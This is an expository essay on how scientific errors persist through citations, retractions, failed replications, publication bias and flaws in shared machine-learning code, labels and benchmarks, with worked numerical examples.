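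If a claim is retold five times, and each retelling has an 8% chance of seriously misstating it, the chance of at least one serious misstatement is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody goes back to the source. The true figure for a popular claim could be higher, because authors who want support for a point may all misstate the claim in the same direction.

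### A badly cited claim can be true

Greenberg did no experiments, and his network can't show whether β amyloid injures muscle, a question specialists have continued to study. Lilleker, Hodgson and colleagues (2019), in *[18F]Florbetapir positron emission tomography*, reported that scans could identify amyloid in the muscles of people with the disease. This gives some support to the idea that amyloid is present but doesn't establish that it causes the damage. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, argued that inflammation comes first. The neglected experiments deserved attention whichever side is right.

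A citation network also leaves out evidence that people never cited. Puy and colleagues recognised that good data on irrigation might have spread informally, so they recalculated the shares from the data. More than a hundred follow-up studies of lung surgery could not establish whether patients lived longer because of the operation or because surgeons had chosen those most likely to survive anyway, so Treasure and his colleagues began a randomised trial.

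## Retracted papers that stay in use

People who cited a five-sentence letter on addiction or a doubtful figure on irrigation had no official warning. A retraction gives one, but only about a single paper, and the journal that issues it can't correct articles in other journals. Anyone who used the retracted paper has to hear about the retraction, work out whether their own conclusions depend on the paper, and, if so, ask their own journal for a correction.

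A retraction doesn't always mean that the results are wrong, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and breaches of research ethics. Nearly a fifth of the about 26,500 retractions assembled in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) involved plagiarism or duplication. A plagiarised result may be sound, so a scientist who relies on it has credited the wrong person but hasn't necessarily made a scientific mistake. Duplicates can do more damage in a meta-analysis, which may count the same patients twice.

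### Why citations continue

Researchers keep copies of papers on their own computers, and a copy downloaded before the retraction isn't marked as retracted. Sharma and Khurana list saved copies among the main reasons for continued citation, along with uncorrected versions on open-access sites and poor notification by journals and databases. They mention a 2022 study of anaesthesia and intensive care in which 89% of the authors who had cited retracted articles were unaware of the retraction. Someone who copies a reference from another paper's list, as the research on misprints suggests many authors do, may never open the page where the notice appears.

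A journal's web page for a retracted paper doesn't always show the retraction. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, describe a paper that *Science* published in 2005 and retracted in 2007. Fifteen years after the retraction, the paper's page on the journal's website still didn't label it as retracted, and readers found the notice only if they downloaded the PDF. The paper had 232 citations before its retraction and 1,192 afterwards.

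Warnings less serious than a retraction are even easier to miss. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and three colleagues. They added in a comment that two publishers had posted many editors' notes on article web pages, but the notes had not reached the indexing services. Another reader had bulk-downloaded the references for 47 retracted papers from Web of Science, a large citation database. The only sign of the retractions was an entry in the "article type" field, and the reader's reference software gave no alert.

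Some papers that cite a retracted paper are already on their way to publication when the retraction appears. Hsiao and Schneider cite average times from submission to publication of 120 to 139 days at two groups of biomedical journals. Another study of medical journals found a median of 224 days and a maximum of 1,034. To allow for this delay, Hsiao and Schneider count a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction. This rule excludes almost a year of citations after a January retraction but only a few days of them after one in late December, so the count still includes some citations that their authors could hardly have avoided.

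Ignorance of the retraction can't explain every citation of a retracted paper. About 18% of authors keep citing their own retracted work, according to an earlier study that Sharma and Khurana cite, and most of them presumably know it was retracted.

### How often authors mention the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider collected all 7,813 retracted papers they could find in PubMed in August 2020, then searched the full text of about two million open-access articles for sentences and table entries that cited them. They found 13,252 such passages from after the year of retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The papers were also cited in much the same parts of articles as before they were retracted, as one would expect if most citing authors didn't know about the retractions.

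Many of the other passages probably cite the retracted paper only in passing, as happened with the faked omega-3 trial. The 5.4% measures how rarely readers of the later papers get a warning.

Authors are much more likely to mention a retraction when it is famous. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted part of it in 2004 and the rest in 2010. Hsiao and Schneider, citing earlier research, report that 38% of the paper's citations between 2005 and 2010 acknowledged the retraction, as did 72% between 2011 and 2018. About 48% of citations to two retracted Covid-19 papers acknowledged the retraction.

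Citation counts alone can also be misleading. Kühberger and colleagues use Wakefield's paper as an example of how little a retraction can achieve, because it received 642 citations in the 12 years before the full retraction and 867 in the 12 years after. But if most of the later authors acknowledged the retraction, many of their citations were probably about the scandal.

The number of papers citing retracted work has grown quickly across biomedicine. *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, which Cabanac and Weber-Boer presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, covers 12.2 million articles published between 2005 and 2024. In 2005, 674 articles cited work that a journal had retracted in an earlier year, compared with 13,927 articles in 2024. The abstract gives the 2024 share as 1.69% of all biomedical articles, but the reported counts work out to 1.42%, up from 0.18%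 in 2005.

The number of biomedical articles grew 2.7-fold over the period, and the average reference list lengthened from about 23 items to 34. The chance that any single reference was to a retracted paper also rose sixfold, from about one in 12,300 to one in 2,200. This doesn't necessarily mean authors have become more careless, because journals now retract far more papers than they did in 2005, which leaves more retracted papers to cite. Still, checking reference lists before publication could have caught many of these citations.

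### Whether a retraction reduces citations

Citations to a typical paper rise for a few years and then decline, so a fall after a retraction may have nothing to do with the retraction. Kühberger and colleagues therefore compared several thousand retracted papers with randomly chosen papers from the same journals and years. They counted citations for up to five years before and five years after each retraction. The table gives the average number of citations per paper per year.

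| When the journal retracted the paper | Retracted papers, before | Retracted papers, after | Comparison papers, before | Comparison papers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | 4.85 | 1.93 | 3.88 | 4.73 |
| Within two years of publication | 0.62 | 1.53 | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Later | 5.46 | 2.15 | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Overall, retracted papers ended up with about 40% as many citations as the comparison papers, but still received nearly two citations a year each.

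Papers retracted within two years received more citations after retraction than before, because they had had little time to attract any beforehand, but the comparison papers gained far more. Studies that only compare citations before and after retraction can therefore miss its effect. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, for instance, reports that of 792 retracted articles with at least one citation, 30% received more citations after retraction than before, and takes the continued citations as a sign that retraction made little difference. The same pattern could appear even if retraction had prevented most of the later citations each paper would have received.

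Studd and his colleagues found little evidence that notices of any kind had a meaningful effect on citations. They followed 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. Members of the team had reported the papers to the journals in 2019 over suspected misconduct and irregular data. Journals have since retracted 23, attached expressions of concern to 38 and put some other notice on 41. The remaining 70 have no notice. According to Retraction Watch, citations to papers with and without notices rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in similar ways.

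One likely reason for the different result is that the notices came late, about five years after publication on average. Citations were around their peak by then and about to fall anyway, so a further drop is harder to see. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because the later retractions in Kühberger's study also cut citations by more than half, while citations to the comparison papers hardly changed.

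The kind of notice probably matters too. Every marked paper in the larger study had been retracted, whereas 79 of Asemi's 102 marked papers had only a lesser warning, which databases may not have recorded. With only 23 retractions, a moderate effect could go unnoticed. The 70 unmarked papers had drawn the same allegations, which complicates the comparison. If researchers had become wary of Asemi's work in general, citations to both groups would have fallen, and comparing the groups would not reveal the drop.

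Studd and his colleagues think their result applies widely, since the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the study of citation passages, told Retraction Watch that she was less convinced. The variety of journals makes it unlikely that one bad editor explains the result, but all the papers come from one author in one field. The larger study is a better guide to the effects of an average retraction, while Asemi's case is more informative about what happens when journals take years to act and then mostly choose something milder than retraction.

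### Retracted trials in medical reviews

Researchers can measure the effect of retracted papers on later results most clearly in medicine, because a meta-analysis shows exactly how much each trial contributed. They can remove a retracted trial and repeat the calculation.

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called VITALITY. The team identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched everything that cited them. About a quarter of the trials had contributed data to later systematic reviews, which use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question. The team found 847 such reviews, containing 3,902 meta-analyses that it could reproduce. It first repeated each original calculation, accepting only tiny differences from rounding, and then recalculated the result without the retracted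 trials.

Removing the retracted papers changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, for example from favouring a treatment to favouring the alternative. It changed statistical significance in 16.0% and both in 3.9%, so about one meta-analysis in five changed in at least one of these ways (8.4 + 16.0 − 3.9 = 20.5%). The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%.

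Meta-analyses of few trials were more vulnerable. The odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with twenty or more. Suppose, for example, that five equally large trials test a treatment, each with a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. Four find a benefit of 0.1, and a faked one reports 0.9. The average is 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.44, so the treatment seems to work. Without the fake, the average is 0.10 and the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30, which includes zero. With nineteen honest trials instead of four, removing the fake would only lower the average from 0.14 to 0.10, and the result would stay significant.

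Some of the changes in significance may have little to do with bad data. Removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves fewer patients and widens the confidence interval, which can push a result near the threshold across it. The recalculated figures could also be wrong, because they may still include faulty trials that haven't been retracted. Journals have not retracted 149 of Asemi's 172 papers.

In a second study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues looked only at reviews in 25 leading general medical journals. According to a summary by CRESS, the French research centre whose methods team carried out the study, they found 50 systematic reviews that included at least one retracted study and recalculated 166 meta-analyses. Significance changed in 11%, somewhat less often than in VITALITY, but the effect changed by at least half in 19%, slightly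 more often. Reviews in leading journals seem to have had much the same problem.

The summary also reports that 96% of the new estimates fell within the original confidence intervals, but an estimate can change substantially and still fall within its original interval. In the five-trial example, the corrected estimate of 0.10 lies just inside the original interval of 0.09 to 0.44, even though the estimate has fallen by more than 60% and the evidence of a benefit has disappeared. The team judged that seven of the 50 reviews (14%) would have needed a clinically meaningful change to the findings in their abstracts, which is a better guide to the practical damage.

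Of these reviews, 74% were published before the retraction, so their authors had not ignored any warning, and checking every reference on the day of publication would not have helped. Someone would have had to recheck the review later. This also limits what we can learn from citation counts, because a review that used a faked trial before the trial was retracted doesn't add to the count of post-retraction citations, no matter how many doctors keep reading it.

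Xu and colleagues then found that 157 medical guideline documents used evidence from 68 systematic reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted. A reply to the journal, *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, points out that about four in five meta-analyses did not change in direction or significance. It also argues that guideline panels consider other evidence, possible harms and patients' preferences, so a distorted review doesn't always lead to a distorted recommendation.

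Both points are right, and they are reasons not to dismiss every review that used a retracted trial. Most of the pooled results had enough support from other trials to hold up without the retracted ones. But a doctor can't tell which results held up until someone has repeated the calculation, and it makes sense to start with the reviews that have few trials. The argument about guidelines is harder to assess because it doesn't include a count of the recommendations that would have stayed the same, and neither does VITALITY. Patients might therefore have received worse advice because of the 157 documents, but nobody knows how many did.

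Guideline writers also cite papers after their retraction. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer searched the references of 20,553 guidelines and found 107, about one in 190, that cited papers retracted more than five years earlier. Five years is too long for publication delays to explain these citations. The team also checked 42 randomly chosen references by hand. Guideline writers mentioned the retraction in none of these cases and expressed doubt about the paper's methods or conclusions in only two. The team couldn't find a retraction notice for four of the 42, so the databases behind these counts also contain some errors.

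### A meta-analysis on ChatGPT in education

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University, published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of students who used ChatGPT. It appeared in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, a large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average student who used ChatGPT ahead of about 81% of those who didn't. Other researchers cited the paper over 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

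Critics urged the journal's editors to consider retracting Wang and Fan's paper after two weeks of correspondence with the pair failed to resolve its problems. Their critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, lists numerous mistakes in extracting data from the underlying studies, along with inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. In *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, another group reported finding no evidence for the effect after allowing for *publication bias*, the tendency of studies with favourable results to be published more often than others.

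The journal retracted the paper in April 2026. Its notice, as quoted in a press report carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions. The authors did not respond to the journal. Readers can see from the notice that they should stop relying on the paper, but a teacher or researcher who had used one of its more specific findings would need the critics' papers to learn what was wrong.

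At least one study of the paper was finished before the retraction and published afterwards, in *Computers & Education*. In it, Alyssa Lawson and colleagues analysed the paper together with another favourable meta-analysis. According to NEPC, they concluded that most of the underlying research had failed to compare ChatGPT with a suitable alternative. An automatic count would record their study as one more citation of a retracted paper, although they cited the paper to criticise it.

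Their criticism applies to much more than one paper. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) covers 39 meta-analyses on AI in education, all of which found substantial benefits. It reports that Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, some of which he said were visible in the abstracts of the pooled studies. In one of those studies, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of three hours' teaching.

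O'Neill's audit is a preprint and did not examine 25 of the 39 meta-analyses, although Justin Reich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who hosted a webinar on the findings, called all of them flawed. By October 2026 the 14 papers had more than 3,000 citations and were gaining about 200 a month. Journals had retracted only one of the 39 meta-analyses, Wang and Fan's.

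## Findings that fail to replicate and keep their influence

A failed replication, unlike a retraction, doesn't change the status of the original paper. It appears as a separate paper, often in a different journal. The reference manager Zotero has alerted its users to retracted papers since 2019. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) suggests a similar alert for replications, but notes that it would be harder to build because someone has to judge which new studies are relevant tests of the old one.

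Scientists can also dispute a failed replication, sometimes with good reason. The effect may be real, and the new study may have been too small to detect it, changed an important condition or mishandled its data. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* describes failed replications in a large psychology project where the original authors later found problems in the replicators' data. Most of these objections are now posted online next to the replication records, but nobody has changed the verdicts from "failed" to "inconclusive", so a mistaken replication can also go uncorrected.

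### How often findings replicate

A project published in 2015 repeated 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the replications met the usual test of success, a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Later projects had more success with economics experiments (11 of 18) and with social science papers from *Nature* and *Science* (13 of 21). Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments held up.

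A much larger programme called SCORE, with 865 researchers, published its results in April 2026. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers. Of these claims, 55% replicated, or 49% after adjusting for papers that contributed several claims. The rate also depended on how success was defined, ranging from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging the same replications.

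Karolinska Institutet, one of the participating universities, overstated the findings in the title of its press release, *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. A study needs about 330 people to have that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but the same study would have only about a 44% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that the original papers exaggerated.

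### Citations after a failed replication

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations to 80 papers from the psychology, economics and *Nature*/*Science* replication projects, of which 40 had failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap existed before the replication results came out and hardly changed afterwards. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also examined later papers that cited any of 34 failed studies, and found that only 12% of these papers acknowledged the failed replication or other contrary evidence.

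UC San Diego announced in its press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, that papers that can't be replicated "are cited 153 times more". The 153 is a difference in the number of citations, not a ratio, though the study's own wording, "cited 153 times less", is easy to misread this way. The data contain 20,252 citing papers, or about 253 for each of the 80 originals. Since the two groups were the same size, a difference of 153 means roughly 330 citations for each paper that failed to replicate and 177 for each that replicated, a little under twice as many. These figures are approximate because the 153 comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the replication projects.

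Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may apply lower standards to more interesting results. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted fairly well which studies would fail to replicate, so reviewers could presumably have had similar doubts. The study couldn't test this explanation, and a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog offered a simpler one, arguing that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention. The citation gap would then appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike. The blog post, which has the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), objects to sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether one repeat study passed a significance threshold.

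The citation gap is much less clear in psychology. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, found practically no difference in citations between psychology papers that replicated and those that didn't, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant when the psychology project is considered alone. It is therefore uncertain whether unreliable papers generally attract more citations.

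*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, which covers 95 of the psychology replications, also reports little sign that citations change after a failed replication. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, but he could not distinguish this from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication.

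Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number expected from its earlier trend. Citations averaged 20.8 a year, 14% below the expected 24.1, and the shortfall grew with time. Other criticism of the same papers may have caused part of the shortfall.

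These results can be reconciled. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated that the citation gap narrowed by about 1.2 citations a year after the failures were published, but the margin of error includes a narrowing of about three. That is close to the decline Clark and colleagues found, so the smaller studies could easily have missed a decline of this size. A failed replication probably reduces a paper's citations, but by much less than the roughly 60% in Kühberger's study of retractions.

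Hardwicke and colleagues read the citing passages because citation counts don't show whether the remaining citations are favourable. They chose four prominent cases in which many laboratories had jointly repeated a psychology study with at least 23 times as many participants as the original. One case was ego depletion, the idea that exercising self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The classic 1998 experiment had 67 participants and reported an effect of about two standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

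Before the replication, 79% of the articles citing the 1998 paper did so favourably, and afterwards 77% did. In 2019 only 18% of the citing articles mentioned the replication. Its result was open to some dispute, because the laboratories had used a computer task adapted from a 2014 study instead of the original procedure. Specialists citing the 2014 study usually did mention the replication, in over 88% of their articles. But that study had only 36 citations by the end of 2019, whereas the 1998 paper had 1,974.

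Across the four cases, 60 articles cited the replication and still cited the original favourably, and about half of them gave a reason for doing so. Of the 58 counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected, 45 were that the replication had differed in some important way or that the effect appears only under certain conditions. Such arguments can be correct, but researchers can also use them to defend a false claim indefinitely, because no two studies are identical. *Psychology, replication & beyond* suggests that psychologists mostly abandon an idea because they lose interest in it, and seldom because a negative result has refuted it.

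### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

The negative results discussed so far were published, but many never are. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of what happens to a claim when negative results go unpublished.

In the model, researchers repeatedly test one claim. Each test has a false positive rate of α and a false negative rate of β. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ₀ of the negative ones. Readers know α and β but don't account for the unpublished negative results.

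Let q be the probability that readers give to the claim. After each published result they update the log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). A positive paper adds

d₁ = ln((1 − β)/α)

and a negative paper adds

d₀ = ln(β/(1 − α)),

which is a negative number. When q passes an upper threshold, the field accepts the claim as a fact and stops testing it. When q falls below a lower threshold, the field drops the claim.

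Suppose tests give the wrong answer one time in five (α = β = 0.2). Each positive paper then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and each negative paper divides them by 4. Readers start at even odds and accept the claim once they are 99.9% sure, or at odds of 999 to 1. Since 4⁵ is 1,024, they accept it once positive papers outnumber negative ones by five, and drop it if negative papers lead by five.

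If the claim is false, 100 tests produce about 20 positive results and 80 negative ones. If journals publish them all, readers see four negative papers for every positive one and will almost certainly drop the claim. If journals publish only a tenth of the negative results, readers see 20 positive papers and 8 negative ones. They accept the false claim with probability 1/(1 + r⁵), where r is the number of negative papers per positive paper. With a laxer standard of 90%, a lead of two papers is enough, and the probability becomes 1/(1 + r²).

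| Negative results published | Negative papers per positive paper | False claim accepted, 90% standard | False claim accepted, 99.9% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Half | 2 | 20% | 3% |
| A quarter | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth | 0.4 | 86% | 99% |

Demanding more evidence helps in the first two rows but hurts in the last. When most of the papers that readers see are wrong, waiting for more of them makes the wrong conclusion more certain. True claims almost always gain acceptance too, so acceptance is weak evidence that a claim is true.

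An error rate of one in five is higher than the 5% that researchers usually state for false positives. But even with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results were at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. In practice, negative results can be less likely than that to be published. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, three were published as negative and five were published with their results recast as positive.

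Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one have a higher false positive rate than they state. In the model, readers who assume this rate is 5% when it is really 25% can accept false claims even when journals publish every result.

A possible remedy in the model is that a negative result is more surprising, and so perhaps easier to publish, when everyone believes the claim. Suppose that in the last row of the table the published share of negative results rises in step with belief, from 10% when nobody believes the claim to 100% when everybody does. Under the 99.9% standard, the chance of accepting the false claim then falls from 99% to about 2%.

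That is a strong argument for publishing failed replications of famous findings. But the model assumes that readers take account of every published result, and the citation studies suggest that many don't. Publishing a failed replication doesn't change the beliefs of readers who never hear about it. The percentages are also only illustrative, because they depend on the error rates chosen and on the assumption that no flaw affects all the tests.

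### The search for depression genes

Depression is partly inherited, and in the 1990s researchers began looking for the genes responsible. Reading a whole genome was too expensive, so they studied *candidate genes*, chosen because they seemed biologically plausible. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. A stretch of DNA near the start of this gene, called 5-HTTLPR, has a short and a long version. Early studies linked it to depression, but attempts to replicate them gave inconsistent results.

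In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. If so, earlier studies might have disagreed because they had ignored stress. Their paper had over 8,000 citations by mid-2018, and more than a hundred publications tested the combination of 5-HTTLPR and stress. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a 2013 search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Meta-analyses of the published studies covered 26 genes and found a significant result for seven, including the serotonin transporter gene, but they didn't settle the matter.

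Studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments were much too small. A review of 103 such studies published between 2000 and 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. Geneticists later scanned the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people, and the strongest variant they found for depression had such a small effect that a study would need about 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Selective publication probably hid the problem. In the same review, 96% of the new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones.

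In 2019 Richard Border of the University of Colorado Boulder and his colleagues tested the 18 most studied candidate genes for depression on data from about 620,000 people. The genes were no more closely associated with depression than randomly chosen ones, according to CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019). The team also found no clear evidence that the genes interacted with childhood trauma, recent trauma or poverty.

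Border's team found that childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66, so their data were good enough to show a known cause. This matters because defenders of candidate genes had argued that big studies measure depression and stress too crudely to detect the genes' effects. The estimated odds ratio for the interaction between childhood trauma and 5-HTTLPR was 0.99, where 1 means no interaction. In simulations, the team could detect effects large enough for small studies to find, even with half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports decided by coin toss. One gene, DRD2, was associated with depression in one of the two main datasets but not in the other.

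Most of the earlier studies had collected their own data, so they didn't strictly depend on the 2003 paper. They shared a choice of genes, small samples and a system that favoured positive results. Journals had little reason to retract any of them, since honest work without mistakes can produce a false positive. But a study that assumed 5-HTTLPR raises the risk of depression, and used that assumption to explain something else, did depend on the claim.

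The team urged researchers to abandon candidate-gene hypotheses for depression, and some have. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023) cites Border's results to support a shift towards scanning the whole genome. Others have kept studying candidate genes. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, a 2021 study of patients in Pakistan, found no association but recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (2022), by Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, covered work published up to March 2019. In June 2026 another review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, still assessed whether candidate genes alter the link between exercise and depression, though it warned that a large and reliable effect from any single common variant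 was unlikely.

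## Errors inherited through shared code, datasets and evaluation harnesses

A faulty line in a shared software library puts errors into the results of any analysis that runs it, whatever the researchers believe. They usually can't choose to leave the fault out, whereas a psychologist who learns that an effect failed to replicate can stop citing it.

Machine learning relies heavily on shared parts like this. Researchers often train a model with other people's code and data, then test it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. An *evaluation harness* is the shared software that runs a model on a benchmark and scores its answers. A fault in any of these affects every user in much the same way, so it causes correlated errors. Chang's program caused such errors in five papers from one laboratory, and a fault in a popular library can cause them in every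 laboratory that installs it.

Once the maintainers repair a library, every run with the new version is free of the fault, but published results stay as they were until someone repeats the work. A paper may not include enough detail for a reader to tell whether the fault affected its results, as with the chemistry script that depended on the operating system.

### An average of averages

Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training program measures how badly the model predicted a batch of texts, which is called the *loss*, and then adjusts the model to reduce it. Large batches need a lot of memory, so some programs use *gradient accumulation*: they split a batch into mini-batches and add up the adjustments computed from each before changing the model. This should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Hugging Face's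 *Gradient accumulation* gives an example in which four mini-batches of eight texts replace one batch of 32.

Much of the software used to train language models had a fault in gradient accumulation. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), posted on 15 October by Unsloth, a maker of training software, described the fault as universal. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that it affected the training program in Transformers, the company's library for language models.

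The programs had averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If there are G mini-batches, and mini-batch i has n_i tokens with a total loss of S_i, the correct figure is

(S₁ + … + S_G) / (n₁ + … + n_G)

but the programs computed

(S₁/n₁ + … + S_G/n_G) / G.

The faulty formula gives the correct loss when every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. But suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct loss is 2.2, but the faulty formula gives 3.0, because each token in the short mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducibility* (muellerzr, 2024) explains that the fault mattered for language models because they usually train on texts of different lengths.

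The fault did not affect runs without gradient accumulation or with mini-batches of equal length, so Unsloth's statement that it harmed everyone's training runs is too broad. A paper comparing two training methods might also have identified the better one if the fault affected both equally. But if one method used texts of similar length and the other used a mixture of lengths, the fault could have decided the comparison. The only sure way to find out is to retrain the models, which takes far more computing than installing the repaired library.

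According to Plushcap's summary of Unsloth's post, someone first identified the problem in 2021, about three years before the general repair. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, an August 2026 change to another training library, corrects a similar error in losses that combine two passes through a model. The program had divided only one of the two gradients by the number of mini-batches, so with four mini-batches the other gradient was four times too large.

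### Wrong labels

Wrong labels in a test set can make a model's score wrong even when the code is correct. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for mislabelled examples in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Their software flagged suspicious labels, which people then checked. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

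Wrong labels in a few per cent of a test set can reverse the order of two strong models. Suppose two models classify 1,000 images, 30 of which have wrong labels. Model A is better, but Model B has learned some of the labellers' habitual mistakes from its training data. It repeats their mistake on 12 of the 30 images, and those answers are scored as correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 970 well-labelled images | 940 | 930 |
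| Correct on the 30 mislabelled images | 30 | 18 |
| Matches the wrong label | 0 | 12 |
| Images classified correctly | 970 | 948 |
| Score on the test | 940 | 942 |

Model A is really ahead by 2.2 percentage points, but the test puts Model B ahead by 0.2. In general, let w be the share of wrong labels, d the better model's lead on the well-labelled examples, and m the other model's lead in matching the wrong labels. The order reverses when

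w × m > (1 − w) × d.

Here the left side is 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012 and the right side is 0.97 × (10/970) = 0.010. Since m can't exceed 1, wrong labels on 3% of the images can't overturn a lead of more than 30 images on the rest. If both models handle the mislabelled images alike, their scores fall together and their order doesn't change. Label errors are therefore most likely to change the order when the leading models are close together, which is also when people care most about it. Northcutt and his colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, so the assumption about Model B is plausible.

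### Test answers in the training data

A model's score is also misleading if the model received information about the test answers during training, a problem called *leakage*. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and by 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In their main case, research on predicting civil wars, complex machine-learning models did no better than older statistical methods once Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage, although they had seemed to do much better before.

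Leakage is hard to avoid with language models because developers train them on so much public text. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. The original fixes are public on the internet.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether models had seen the benchmark's problems. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

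OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that this parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them. Comparisons between companies are also doubtful, since one company's model may have seen more of the answers than another's.

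### Scoring software and weak baselines

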